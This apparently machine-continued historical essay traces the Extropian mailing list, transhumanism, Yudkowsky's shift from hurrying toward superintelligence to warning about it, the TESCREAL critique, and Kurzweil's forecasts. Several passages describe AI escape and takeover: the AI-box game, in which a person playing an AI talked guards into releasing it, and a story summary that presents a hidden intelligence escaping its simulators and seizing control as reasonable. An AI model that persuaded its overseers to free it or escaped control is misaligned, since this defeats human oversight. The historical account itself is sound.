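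All this depended on very few people. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 who followed the email list. The Extropy Institute, which More and Bell founded in 1992, operated from an upstairs office in More's apartment, and More admitted it was barely getting by. It had already held its first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994, where Moravec gave a keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede people. The journalist Ed Regis attended and wrote an article for *Wired*, which IEET credits with making the group much better known.

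The email list mattered more than the institute. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors in the older archive, which covers about eight years. That is about 45 messages a day. Most of the messages had nothing to do with AI. Subject lines from the summer of 2000 mention gun laws, golden rice, a planned floating city and the safety of tofu.

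Transhumanism, like Good's argument, had existed for decades before a community formed around it. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, taught in New York in the 1960s and gathered a circle of optimists called the UpWingers. Bostrom writes that many organizations for life extension, cryonics and space colonization were founded in the 1970s and 1980s, but they were often isolated and had no common worldview. The Extropians brought people with these interests together, and email let them argue every day. The arrival of cheap email therefore explains the timing better than any change in transhumanist belief.

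Max More objects to the suggestion that the Extropians broke up without achieving much. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, he credits people from the community with creating Bitcoin and developing AI and neural networks. He adds that two graduate students with no money started the institute, before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of the movement. The claim about Bitcoin is plausible, since Finney received the first Bitcoin payment and two other list members, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, had proposed digital currencies earlier. But it is unproven, because Bitcoin's inventor used a pseudonym. The claim about neural networks greatly overstates the community's role, since university researchers outside the movement, such as Geoffrey Hinton, did most of the early work.

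### What they wrote about superintelligence

In July 1998 a subscriber called Dan C. suggested that people might be unable to understand a superintelligence's motives because it would be so much more intelligent than they are. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, asked why Dan C. assumed such a close link between intelligence and motives. Hanson thought greater intelligence mostly changes a creature's tactics. He proposed two ways to predict future minds' motives, which were to ask which motives help their owners spread and which ones future minds would inherit from present creatures. Both methods led him to expect that future minds would colonize space and would not want to die. Fourteen years later, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separated intelligence from goals in a similar way.

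That September Hanson persuaded the list to spend two weeks discussing Vinge's idea of the Singularity, and Vinge took part. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves fifteen of the messages. Finney questioned the popular comparison of people facing a superintelligence to insects facing people. He pointed out that a butterfly knows nothing about human thought but still avoids large animals, and that this small piece of knowledge serves it well. People might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

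Hanson doubted that faster computers would bring explosive growth. He argued that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously in the 20th century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too weak for their effect to show up in the growth figures. Vinge reduced his claim to saying that superhuman intelligence looked achievable within years and would bring kinds of progress that people could understand less well than past advances. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

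Three months later Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about what such a machine should value. Bostrom wrote that he was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked. It might know what was good but not be motivated to do it. He wanted its designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. In a message of 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers would make mistakes, and that a machine improving itself might magnify them. For example, a machine that had to preserve "humans" under too rigid a definition might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He wanted the machine to look for correct answers about morality and follow them, and wrote that it would be immoral to make sure that it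 was kind to people.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that if the designers got it wrong, then "possibly we're fucked." But he thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that let people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat. He said he would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive and nobody should expect them to engineer their own martyrdom.

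In September 2000 another subscriber, Jon Reeves, asked why an AI would bother to spend the time and energy needed to exterminate billions of people. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that it would have no motive to, but that the danger was it would see no particular difference between people and other matter and would use them for spare parts. Reeves had also suggested that a superintelligence would value diversity, as most thinking beings do. Yudkowsky replied that Reeves could only mean most humans, and that an AI's friendliness would exist only "because the programming team put it there". By then he was much closer to the position he had attacked in 1998.

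These exchanges are good evidence that the modern form of the worry took shape among transhumanists, because the wider transhumanist hopes appear throughout them. Bostrom, for example, proposed that a safe machine should value people's "gradual metamorphoses into posthumans" and allow them to upload (move their minds into computers). Someone who shared only Good's premises would have had no reason to ask for either. The exchanges are much weaker evidence of a common creed, since Hanson, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all took superintelligence seriously but disagreed about how fast it would come, what goals it would have and whether anyone should try to control it.

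### A more academic branch

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, ten years after the Extropians began publishing. They wanted an organization that was open to transhumanists of every political view and that universities could take seriously. Bostrom writes that it was meant to be free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

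The association used the methods of a learned society. Bostrom wrote a long FAQ with contributions from Pearce, More and others, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. The association also started a scholarly journal and an annual conference. The sociologist James Hughes became its secretary after a 2001 meeting with Bostrom and the philosopher Mark Walker, and it soon adopted a constitution and registered as a nonprofit. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, roughly eight times the number of paid-up members McClellan had counted ten years earlier.

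It also brought in people with other priorities. Pearce mainly wanted to abolish suffering in people and animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering. Hughes wanted governments to regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, a position far from support for private ownership of the air. The 2009 version of the association's declaration calls for urgent work to reduce existential risks and for concern for all sentient beings, including "any future artificial intellects". That version is too late to show what the founders believed in 1998, but it shows that the risk of extinction had become part of official transhumanism by 2009.

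### The forecasts of 1995

In 1995 seven futurists, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when the movement's hopes would be realized, such as indefinite lifespans and machines that could consume asteroids and reproduce. Drexler's forecasts turned out to be the least accurate. He expected fully developed molecular manufacturing, revived cryonics patients and uploaded human minds by 2026, but that year is almost over and none of these exists.

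Drexler's defenders have answered that he would deserve credit if his predictions came true within another thirty years, since he would then have been wrong only by a factor of two. They can also point out that in 1986 he predicted a worldwide system of linked documents within a decade, when hardly anyone expected one, and the web arrived on time. His predictions about reviving frozen people and scanning brains for uploading failed because both depended on molecular machines, which did not arrive.

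List members also exchanged predictions of when AI would arrive. In the October 1997 thread *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, one subscriber cited Moravec's prediction that a $10 million supercomputer would have the power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Another thought Yudkowsky's guess of 2008 was not far off, at least for the first steps. Supercomputers with the power Moravec had specified did arrive before 2010, but human-level AI did not.

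The forecasts matter because hindsight changes how people read the archive. Machine intelligence has since advanced far more than cryonics or molecular manufacturing, so readers now search the list for messages about AI and find that its members were ahead of their time. If molecular assemblers had arrived and AI had stalled, readers would see the same 130,000 messages as the founding papers of nanotechnology.

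### The charge of eugenics

Critics have long found the movement sinister. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* describes the Extropians as advocates of "what is basically eugenics", because they wanted a class of enhanced superbeings who would colonize the universe. Even *The Extropian Creed*, which treats the movement as worth attention, finds in it a Social Darwinist readiness to let the weak fall behind.

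The best-known version of the charge came from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former member of the circles they criticize. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) groups transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under an acronym made from their initials. Singularitarians believe that the Singularity is coming and that people should help it go well. Followers of Goertzel's modern version of cosmism look forward to minds spreading through the universe and merging with technology. Longtermists hold that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority.

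Gebru and Torres argue that the seven are one tradition. The eugenicists of the early 20th century wanted to perfect humanity by deciding who should have children. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists pursued the same aim through genetic engineering and machines instead of selective breeding. Their successors looked to AGI to build a utopia, and rich donors funded the attempt. Gebru and Torres conclude that this tradition drives the race for AGI, and that the race harms people whom the supposed utopia leaves out. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify what would count as working properly. Gebru and Torres would instead build systems for specific tasks.

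Proponents of this view offer several kinds of evidence. The same people turn up under several of the labels. Bostrom, for example, was on the Extropian list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to shape longtermism. The same donors supported several of the institutes. Some of the texts also use the vocabulary of eugenics. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he thought other technologies would overtake any such slow change. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* lends the view some support too, as it includes a statement that progress requires allowing selection and that enforced equality of outcome leads to stagnation. But the same passage recommends a "live and let live" attitude to anyone who does not threaten force, so it reads more like an argument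 against redistribution than one for controlling births.

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, makes a narrower argument about effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023), she draws on the movement's own writings to argue that the public and new recruits heard mainly about global poverty, while committed members heard about AI and existential risk. She traces the latter agenda to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists. On her reading, effective altruism made transhumanism respectable by presenting it alongside charities that distribute mosquito nets, and the interest in AI that surprised outsiders in the 2020s had been there from the start.

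Effective altruism did have connections to transhumanism. Toby Ord, who co-founded the effective altruist group Giving What We Can in 2009, had already written a paper with Bostrom that defended improving human intelligence against what they saw as a bias towards the status quo. The Centre for Effective Altruism later shared offices with Bostrom's institute. It is harder to show that anyone used poverty as a cover. Charities commonly advertise their most popular work first, much of the movement's money did go to mosquito nets and similar programmes, and the writing about AI was on public websites that a curious recruit could read.

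### What the archive can and cannot prove

The writer Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist, replied to Gebru and Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024). Brennan mainly objects that the label lumps together people who disagree, often about the very things the critics care about. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen, whom critics often put in the same bundle, listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. A single tradition is unlikely to explain both why some people want to build a technology and why others want to ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that both men expect AGI to decide humanity's future, and that this shared expectation makes the labs important. The two men do share that belief, but it connects them much less than a common ideology would.

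More and Bostrom give the movement a different ancestry. The 1998 version of More's *The Extropian Principles* presents transhumanism as a relative of humanism, which also favours reason, progress and human well-being over outside authority. Bostrom traces it to the Enlightenment, especially to the philosopher Condorcet, who suggested in the 1790s that medicine might extend life without any fixed limit. Bostrom also discusses eugenics at some length. He reports that American authorities forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and says that transhumanists condemn all such coercion. But when he credits Julian Huxley with what seems to be the first use of "transhumanism", he mentions Huxley's work for UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund but not for the Eugenics Society.

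Part of the dispute is over what "eugenics" means. If it means any attempt to give future people better traits, a couple who screen embryos for a fatal disease are practising it, and most transhumanists would have to accept the label. If it means the state deciding who may have children, transhumanists have opposed it more firmly than many governments did. The critics' better argument is that free choices can still express a shared ranking of human lives. If thousands of parents each choose against deafness, there will be fewer deaf people, even though no official ordered it.

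The archive shows who was on the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* repeats a roll of notable members that includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, Finney, Dai, Szabo, Kurzweil and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. No founder of DeepMind or OpenAI is on the roll. Membership is weak evidence of belief, because people joined to argue, and Assange and Yudkowsky took very different things from the list. It is harder to prove that members inherited a doctrine. The messages do show the fear of superintelligence passing from one person to another, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer and change each other's positions. No comparable record connects Huxley to the Extropians, only the word "transhumanism" and some similar ideas. The line of descent that Bostrom himself draws from Condorcet also lacks such a record.

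The most damaging document in the archive is an email that Bostrom sent to the list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student. He was defending blunt speech, and his example was the sentence that black people are more stupid than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, then used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material, he published the email himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it, and said he had apologized on the list within a day of sending it. He blamed unequal schooling, nutrition and health care for some differences in ability, but left it to experts to say whether genes also play a part.

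Critics treat the email as evidence that transhumanism inherited more than vocabulary from eugenics. Many thought the apology made things worse because it left open the claim that had caused the most offence. Bostrom's defenders stress his youth, his prompt first apology and the lack of anything similar in his published work. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words outright. Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The email proves that one future leader of the community held a racist belief in 1996 and felt able to state it to the Extropians. Showing that the group shared the belief, or that it shaped Bostrom's later writing about machines, would require the replies and many more emails like it.

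Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, extended the critique in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which argues that the promised future of superintelligence, immortality and space colonies is bad science as well as bad politics. *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast series The Last Invention, gives an even simpler history. It traces ChatGPT, AGI and the fear of AI to "one weird" group of 1980s futurists, leaving out Turing, Good and the university researchers who built the technology. More has kept objecting to such portraits, including in a September 2025 essay, listed in *Extropic Thoughts*, on "misrepresentations of transhumanism" by the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty.

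The old list members also still disagree with one another. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a debate on the future of AI among More, Yudkowsky, the artist Natasha Vita-More and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. Yudkowsky still regarded advanced AI as a major threat to human existence, while others put more weight on the danger of failing to build it.

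## Whether the turn from hope to fear was a break

Yudkowsky was the main pessimist in that debate, but in 1996 he had been one of the most impatient people on the Extropian list. Insiders usually say that he saw the danger and changed his mind, and that the community did so with him. Critics reply that the community kept its old picture of the future and only went from hoping for it to fearing it.

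If an argument held the community together, as the argument view claims, a new step in that argument should have changed its members' plans. If shared hopes did, as the transhumanist view claims, the plans should have stayed the same despite the bad news. Yudkowsky's texts are a good test because he published at almost every stage.

### The case for hurrying

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky told the list about his new essay, "Staring Into the Singularity". He described it in *Sites* (1996) as an attempt to make clear how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

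He explained his reasons in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalled noticing that his own moral code had taken intelligence to work out, and that nobody could explain a moral puzzle to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". Another of the posts, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument he built on this in 1997:

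1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, every choice is worth the same, so this possibility can't count for or against any choice.
3. People should therefore act as if some outcomes really are better.
4. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to say which, so people need a superintelligence to find out.
5. A superintelligence that found out would act accordingly.
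6. So building one is right, if anything is.

Let p be the chance that real values exist, and V the value of building the machine if they do. If they don't, building it has zero value, so the expected value of building it is pV. If V is positive, even someone 99% sure that life is meaningless should build the machine. Anyone who objected that the machine would kill everyone had to admit either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was wrong.

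Steps 2 and 5 are mistaken. A person who believes there are no objective values may still want to be alive next week, so a universe without them is not worth zero to him. And a machine might work out what is right without caring about it, as Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had assumed any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He warned that he was reconstructing the argument from memory because he found his old writings too painful to reread, but his messages from 1998 fit it well.

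In that exchange Bostrom also questioned the hurry. He accepted that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but thought people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky answered that any delay did harm, and that circumstances could only affect how much. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake.

His earlier fear was of nanotechnology. *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a half-joking post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites his 1999 forecast that a nanotechnological catastrophe would come between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity at 70% or more. If superintelligence could prevent this and would be good by default, delaying it only added danger.

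That October he posted *The next 100 months* (1999), a timeline he hoped would come true. In it, little happens until July 2007, when an organization called the Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power for a day and announces that it is testing an AI. Its press release is full of technical jargon and never mentions the Singularity.

Yudkowsky proposed the institute in January 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called for a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This program would at first be less intelligent than people but able to redesign itself. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, as they had written the operating system Linux. Companies would use it to find bugs and cut the cost of programming, and the resulting industry would improve it further. A nonprofit could apply for foundation grants and accept tax-deductible gifts, and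 Yudkowsky hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of the project. He wrote that its supporters should be ready to evade any government regulation of AI research, by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary.

The plan named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and AI as the way to escape that danger. It defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity for good. A war that killed billions "would probably count as at least a partial failure".

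### An institute founded to build the machine

The institute started in July 2000 with money from Brian Atkins. Yudkowsky later added a note to the plan, in which he dropped the open-source industry from it. He now thought a private team might need fewer resources than he had expected, and could build the seed AI in three stages. The institute that later became known for warning about AI therefore began as a very small AI laboratory.

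Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned Atkins, who was paying for the project. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled realizing in 2000 that some people, presumably including Atkins, would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins would regret, and he doubted that he could keep such a secret anyway. So he began to consider how programmers could give a machine a fallback morality in case it didn't find one for itself, which he thought was a minor fix.

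His messages from the time support that date. In September 2000, two months after the founding, he told Reeves that an AI would be friendly only if its programmers made it so. That month he also interrupted a long paper on AI design to write a short companion piece on the subject. By April 2001, when he announced it in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), the companion piece was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

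The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out that June. In it, Yudkowsky ruled out any method that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, since it might become smarter or learn the truth. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, and he described both the possible benefit and the possible harm as unlimited.

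One of its examples is a planet where people quarrel violently over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct the cars accordingly, without anyone having to program "left" or "right" into it. Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting real dispute this simple.

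*Creating Friendly AI* kept much of his position from 1998. He still hoped for a machine with better moral judgement than its makers, which would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. But he no longer expected it to care about the right thing without careful design. The policy chapter's headings mark regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus. According to Alex_Altair's summary on the Alignment Forum, the book argued that AI was unique among powerful new technologies because people could give it a conscience, and that a Friendly AI would help with later dangers.

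So far the critics' account fits rather well. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky admits that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and that he still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He had accepted within months of the institute's founding that intelligence might not bring goodness, but he was in as much of a hurry as before.

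### SL4 and the decision to stop

By then much of the argument had moved to SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky started in 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for how advanced a future a person could contemplate calmly. People at level 0 are comfortable with the technology around them, those at level 2 with greatly extended lives, and those at level 4 with superintelligence. Subscribers could discuss how to design a superintelligence without first defending the idea that one was possible.

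One dispute on SL4 was whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up, a remedy Vinge had rejected in 1993. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text chat with anyone who was certain they would never let it out. He persuaded the first two volunteers to release him and announced the results on the list, but kept the conversations secret. A game between two people for a few dollars reveals little about real machines, but the results did suggest that a guard's confidence is poor evidence that he will resist.

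The change of plan came at the end of that year. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces it to a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He already knew that evolution and human intelligence steer events towards unlikely results. This third example led him to see intelligence as an engine that pushes the future into a narrow range of outcomes, with nothing in it to favour good ones. He now thought that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and filled space with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

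Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this turn to late 2002. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write the program. He wrote that he lost standing by doing so, because other people in the field respected those who had code, or who at least said they needed only money to start. He also stopped believing that a sensible argument for taking a risk offered any protection from it.

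Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of these events, or even the years. His account is believable partly because it is so unflattering. It also fits poorly with the view that an argument formed the community. Bostrom had plainly given him the main objection in December 1998, but he didn't act on it for another four years, and it took a worry about a donor and an unfinished story to get him to do so.

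### What humanity would want

In May 2004 Yudkowsky published a new answer to what a superintelligence should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition" he wants B, and a helpful machine would distinguish the two.

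The proposal extends this to everybody. The machine would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. A clear, strong wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a muddled, weak one of 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

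Yudkowsky did not know how to compute any of this, and he called it the easiest part of the problem to explain. The hard part was giving a self-modifying machine any stable goal that wouldn't lead it to kill everyone by accident. A machine trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a machine to find moral truth by pure logic, but by 2004 he wanted it to study what human beings would wish. As in his quarrel with Bostrom, he still refused to write a list of values into the machine by hand, because he thought the programmers would get the list wrong.

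He also changed his mind about faster computers. In 2000 he wanted supercomputers for the final program. By 2004 he thought that more computing power made it easier to build a dangerous machine by trial and error, but "helps not at all" with building a Friendly one.

### Kurzweil's curves

A year later Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the best-known book on the subject, treated faster computers as the main reason for hope. Kurzweil graphed computing power per dollar over a century, from mechanical calculators to microchips. He argued that information technologies improve exponentially, and that when one method reaches its limits another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. He also predicted that brain research would help supply the software, and that by 2029 a machine would pass for a person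 in conversation. By 2045, he thought, machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005. People would share in that intelligence because tiny robots in their brains would connect them to the machines.

The number of years needed is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(T/C), where T is the computing power required and C is the power available now. If computers must become 32,768 times as powerful, that takes 15 doublings, or 15 years at one a year. If the estimate of the brain's power is a thousand times too low, it takes only ten more years. Even large disagreements about the brain's power therefore change such dates little, provided that the trend continues.

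Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) attacked that proviso, arguing that no exponential trend lasts for ever. The number of transistors on a chip had grown from under a thousand to hundreds of millions in forty years. If the trend continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within fifteen years, and the industry had plans for perhaps another hundredfold gain. Transistors are still larger than atoms, but chipmakers found other ways to add computing power, such as running thousands of small processors side by side, which is roughly the kind of substitution Kurzweil had predicted. His date of 2029 seemed extravagant in 2005 but no longer does, while Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI.

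Another objection is that plotting only the speed of machines misses progress in methods. The blog post *anticipating the singularity* (2008) reports a comparison by Geordie Rose, who co-founded the quantum computing company D-Wave. On the problem he chose, the Blue Gene/L supercomputer would take ten years with the best method of 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer of the 1970s, would take three years with the best method of 2007.

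Kurzweil and Yudkowsky reasoned in different ways. Kurzweil's curve combines the work of thousands of companies, so it hardly matters which of them succeed or how. It predicts a quantity and a date, and each year's figures can count against it. Yudkowsky's smiling-faces scenario is about what a single machine would do, given its goal and enough power, which the curve can't predict. The scenario gives no date, and a small difference in the machine's design can change the outcome completely.

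A person could accept both views, using Kurzweil's graphs to judge when a powerful machine will arrive and Yudkowsky's reasoning to judge what it will do. But a smoothly rising curve encourages readers to believe that what it measures is going well. Kurzweil did discuss the dangers. He thought no technical safeguard could contain a greater intelligence, and relied on machines absorbing human values as they merged with people. Yudkowsky had complained about the graphs before the book came out, in a letter to a programmers' magazine that he reposted to the Extropians in July 2001. He objected that "Singularity" had not historically meant the rapid pace of change.

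### Seven years on one stage

Despite this, the two men were allies. Kurzweil's website published *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction to Yudkowsky's theory, in May 2001. Kurzweil also gave the main talk at the first Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held with partners at Stanford in May 2006. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler and More spoke too, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted people to renounce much of the technology the others hoped for. Kurzweil later joined the institute's board. The Summit became the institute's annual public event, and DeepMind's founders approached Thiel there in 2010.

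Optimists could work at the institute without changing their views. Ben Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years, became its director of research. He had given a talk called "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try", and a year later he updated it to nine years "if we really really try". In 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a proof of safety would almost certainly destroy humanity.

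Outsiders had trouble telling the two camps apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

The partnership ended in an orderly way. After the 2012 Summit the institute sold the event to Singularity University, a school for executives and entrepreneurs that Kurzweil had co-founded, and soon afterwards it renamed itself MIRI. The reasons for the new name were partly practical, although it looks like a public break with the optimists. People easily confused the two organizations because both had "Singularity" in their names, and Yudkowsky thought the word had acquired bad associations. Timelines places the change among Muehlhauser's reforms, which also moved the institute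 towards research and improved its relations with effective altruists and AI researchers. The institute had changed its mind long before then and had been warning of catastrophe for years.

### What survived the turn

Yudkowsky kept his belief that superintelligence would decide the future of humanity, and he still wanted it. In a message of 9 December 2002, quoted by a commenter under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered to share his ideas for raising human intelligence with anyone who had $100 million a year to spend on it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the time of his debate with Hanson, he pictured a good superintelligence that gave the world better rules and then disappeared when people no longer needed it. He was less sure that superintelligence would come soon, and he wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) that being concerned about it did not mean expecting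 it shortly.

Yudkowsky stopped believing that superintelligence would turn out well by default, and so no longer saw a duty to hurry. A 2008 exchange with Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, shows how this changed his advice. Legg argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that began with Friendliness would probably not be first and would have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning about nanotechnology in 2000. This time he answered that Friendliness was not a module to add later, and that nobody could see what the problem required "until you can turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock". He had not always managed this himself, since in his 2004 paper he still hoped to finish before anyone else carelessly built an AI.

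Yudkowsky's turn from hope to fear was more than a change of mood, because he drew the opposite practical conclusion from much the same picture of the future. An argument explains that reversal better than the hopes he inherited from transhumanism do. But transhumanism does explain why he never concluded that nobody should ever build a superintelligent machine, as someone who feared it and wanted nothing from it could have. He rejected relinquishment in 2001 and was still planning to build a Friendly AI in 2004.

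The insiders' account is wrong to extend the reversal to the whole community. Bostrom already doubted in 1998 that a superintelligence would be good, so he did not go through the same reversal, and in 2003 he still thought it should probably come as soon as possible. Kurzweil and Goertzel stayed hopeful. The person who reversed himself was a writer in his early twenties, and the institute followed because he made up most of its research staff.

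## The view that writers formed the community

The institute employed very few people, but Yudkowsky was gaining a large audience as a writer. From late 2006 he posted an essay most days on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he later debated Hanson, and in 2009 those essays became the first posts on LessWrong. In 2014, 385 people said in LessWrong's reader survey that they had found the site through a Harry Potter story, slightly more than the Extropy Institute's paid membership in 1995.

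People who credit the writers think such numbers explain more than Good's argument or transhumanist hopes, because both had been available for decades. If they are right, most members should have arrived through reading rather than through friends or organizations. The community should also have grown when popular works came out, and members should share their favourite authors' opinions even on subjects unrelated to AI.

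### Vinge's fiction

Vinge reached readers through stories long before he wrote his essay on the Singularity. In *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a virtual world and hide their real names, because anyone who learns a name has power over its owner. The most dangerous of them, the Mailman, turns out to be an abandoned government program that has been growing on the network. It answers messages only after long delays because it is too slow to imitate a person in live conversation. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers exploring an ancient archive wake a superintelligence that kills them and then conquers whole civilizations.

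The idea of the Singularity as a point nobody can see past began partly as a problem Vinge had in writing fiction, because an author can't easily write a character far cleverer than himself. One of his first stories was about a chimpanzee with a computer-boosted mind. When he tried to write a sequel about a boosted human being, the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. In his later novels, Vinge mostly avoided showing superintelligence directly. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers emerge from suspended time to find the Earth empty, and they never learn for certain whether humanity became something greater or died out. As a teenager, Yudkowsky read Vinge's account of the problem of writing such characters in a story collection, and he has dated his commitment to the Singularity to that page.

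The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) thinks this kind of influence does harm. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, he argues that science fiction makes some ideas attractive whether or not they are valid, and that it gives young readers fantasies they later try to build. But he describes the singularity as a benevolent merger of people and machines, which fits Kurzweil's books much better than Vinge's.

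Few people seem to have come straight from science fiction to LessWrong. In *2014 Survey Results*, only 17 of 1,503 respondents had found the site through fiction other than Yudkowsky's. The question covered only how people found the site, so it would miss anyone who met the idea of superintelligence in a Vinge novel in 1986 and followed a link to LessWrong in 2011. Still, Vinge's fiction probably mattered most for the few readers who became writers themselves.

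### The essays, the novel and a psychiatrist's blog

Most of Yudkowsky's essays taught probability, the psychology of error, evolution and some physics rather than AI, because he had found that people arguing about AI kept running into older disagreements about evidence and minds. A reader could start the essays wanting to make better decisions and first read about superintelligence months later, after coming to trust him.

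The favourites in the 2014 survey fit this description. The most popular essay, with 11 votes, was "An Alien God", which presents natural selection as a designer with no foresight and no mercy. "That Alien Message", with six, is an allegory about AI. A very clever humanity notices that the stars are flashing in a pattern, decodes it, and deduces that much slower beings are running the universe as a simulation. It then quietly gains control of their world. Yudkowsky makes the same point as Vinge did with his slow-thinking jailers, but he keeps the reader on the prisoners' side for a whole story, so escape seems both feasible and reasonable.

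LessWrong opened to other people's posts in March 2009. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and a newcomer with a good objection could get an answer from Yudkowsky the same day. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* appeared in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. In it, Harry's aunt has married a scientist, and Harry arrives at wizard school determined to run experiments on magic. He also regards death as a problem to solve, as the Extropians did.

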